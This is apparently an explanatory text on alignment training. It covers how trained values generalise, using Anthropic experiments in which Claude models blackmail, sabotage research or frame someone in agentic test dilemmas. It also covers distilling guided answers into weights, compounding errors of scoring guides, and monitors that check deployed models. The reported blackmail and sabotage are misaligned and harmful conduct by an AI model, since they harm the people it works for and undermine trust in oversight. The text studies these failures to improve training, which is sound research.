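Rafailov and colleagues measured how often each tuned model's log-probability ratio, its implicit reward, was higher for the answer that people preferred. This accuracy is the usual check on a reward model, but among models of the same size it had no visible relation to the quality of the summaries.

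### How far trained values generalise

Values in the weights are useful only if they hold in situations that the training did not cover. Anthropic's experiments on agentic dilemmas show that whether they do depends heavily on the training text. Before further training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of runs across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

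| Further training on | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 29 | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1 |

In the advice conversations, a person has the dilemma and Claude only talks about it, whereas in the tests Claude has the dilemma itself and can act with tools. Despite this difference, training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit. Training on the dilemmas themselves improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so it mostly made the tests less informative.

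In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Similar gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also aimed at harmlessness, so the result does not show whether the values would survive long training on unrelated tasks. Anthropic notes that Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

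The trained values were also partly tied to the name "Claude". Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. After training on the constitution, models still gave different answers when asked what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe.

In December 2026, Lindsey gave a less favourable overall view, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the account by Kutasov and colleagues, who chose to describe techniques that had generalised surprisingly well and also report training that did not.

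Moving the values into a guide would not remove this problem, because a guide also learns from limited examples. The preference model that misjudged agentic dilemmas had failed to generalise in much the same way as Claude. Chittepu and colleagues both trained and tested their guides on the BeaverTails dataset, so their results provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks. However, a tester can measure a separate guide's judgement in a new situation without waiting for the generator to misbehave there.

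### Distilling guided answers into the weights

A developer can also use a guide to produce training data:

1. The steered system answers a large set of prompts.
2. A check removes answers that are still unsatisfactory.
3. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the generator to write the remaining answers without the guide.

The fine-tuning loss is the average of −ln π(y | x) over the guided answers, where π is the model being trained. This loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence of π from the guided distribution, with the average taken over guided answers. With enough data and a flexible enough model, π therefore learns to reproduce what the guide would have selected.

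In the toy case, best-of-4 gives a good answer 82 percent of the time. A generator that has perfectly learned the distribution of best-of-4 answers reaches the same rate with a single draw. Applying best-of-4 to this new generator raises the rate to 99.9 percent, the same as best-of-16 with the original. Each round multiplies the effective number of draws by four, so four rounds are equivalent to best-of-256 but never need more than four draws per answer. Even if the original generator succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, four rounds raise its success rate to about 23 percent.

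The guide's errors grow at the same pace. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' example, the share of overrated bad answers rises from 1 percent to 4 percent after one round, 15 percent after two and 92 percent after four. Each round looks like mild selection, so a developer who checks only the number of draws per answer would miss the problem. Checking true quality after every round would reveal it.

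*Teaching Claude Why* used a related procedure to create its training sets. Claude wrote its answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. A language model then removed the answers in which Claude had behaved unethically, and the developers deleted the extra instructions before training. The tuned model learned to behave as if the instructions were still there.

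The results also suggest that selection alone transfers little. Filtering Claude's ordinary answers for good behaviour lowered the rate only from 22 to 15 percent, while steering Claude to explain its ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3 percent. When a guide approves an answer, its reasons don't appear in the text, so the tuned model has to infer them from examples. For the advice conversations, Claude also rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate after training was 19 percent instead of about 1. Unlike selection, rewriting can produce a better answer than any in the original batch.

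After distillation, the developer no longer has to run the guide for each answer, and nobody can remove its influence by leaving it out. But the guidance strength is fixed, and changing the values again requires more training. On an unfamiliar prompt, the tuned model has to extrapolate from its training examples, whereas a guide would at least score the new answer directly. Keeping the guide after distillation would restore that check, but the developer would again have to run it for each answer.

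### What laboratories say about deployed scoring models

Anthropic's published accounts describe scoring models mainly as part of training. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude learns its values from documents about its constitution, examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning in varied environments. A preference model supplies scores for the reinforcement learning.

Lindsey describes monitors that check deployed models for misbehaviour but do not choose the generator's tokens. Some of Anthropic's production monitors build on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
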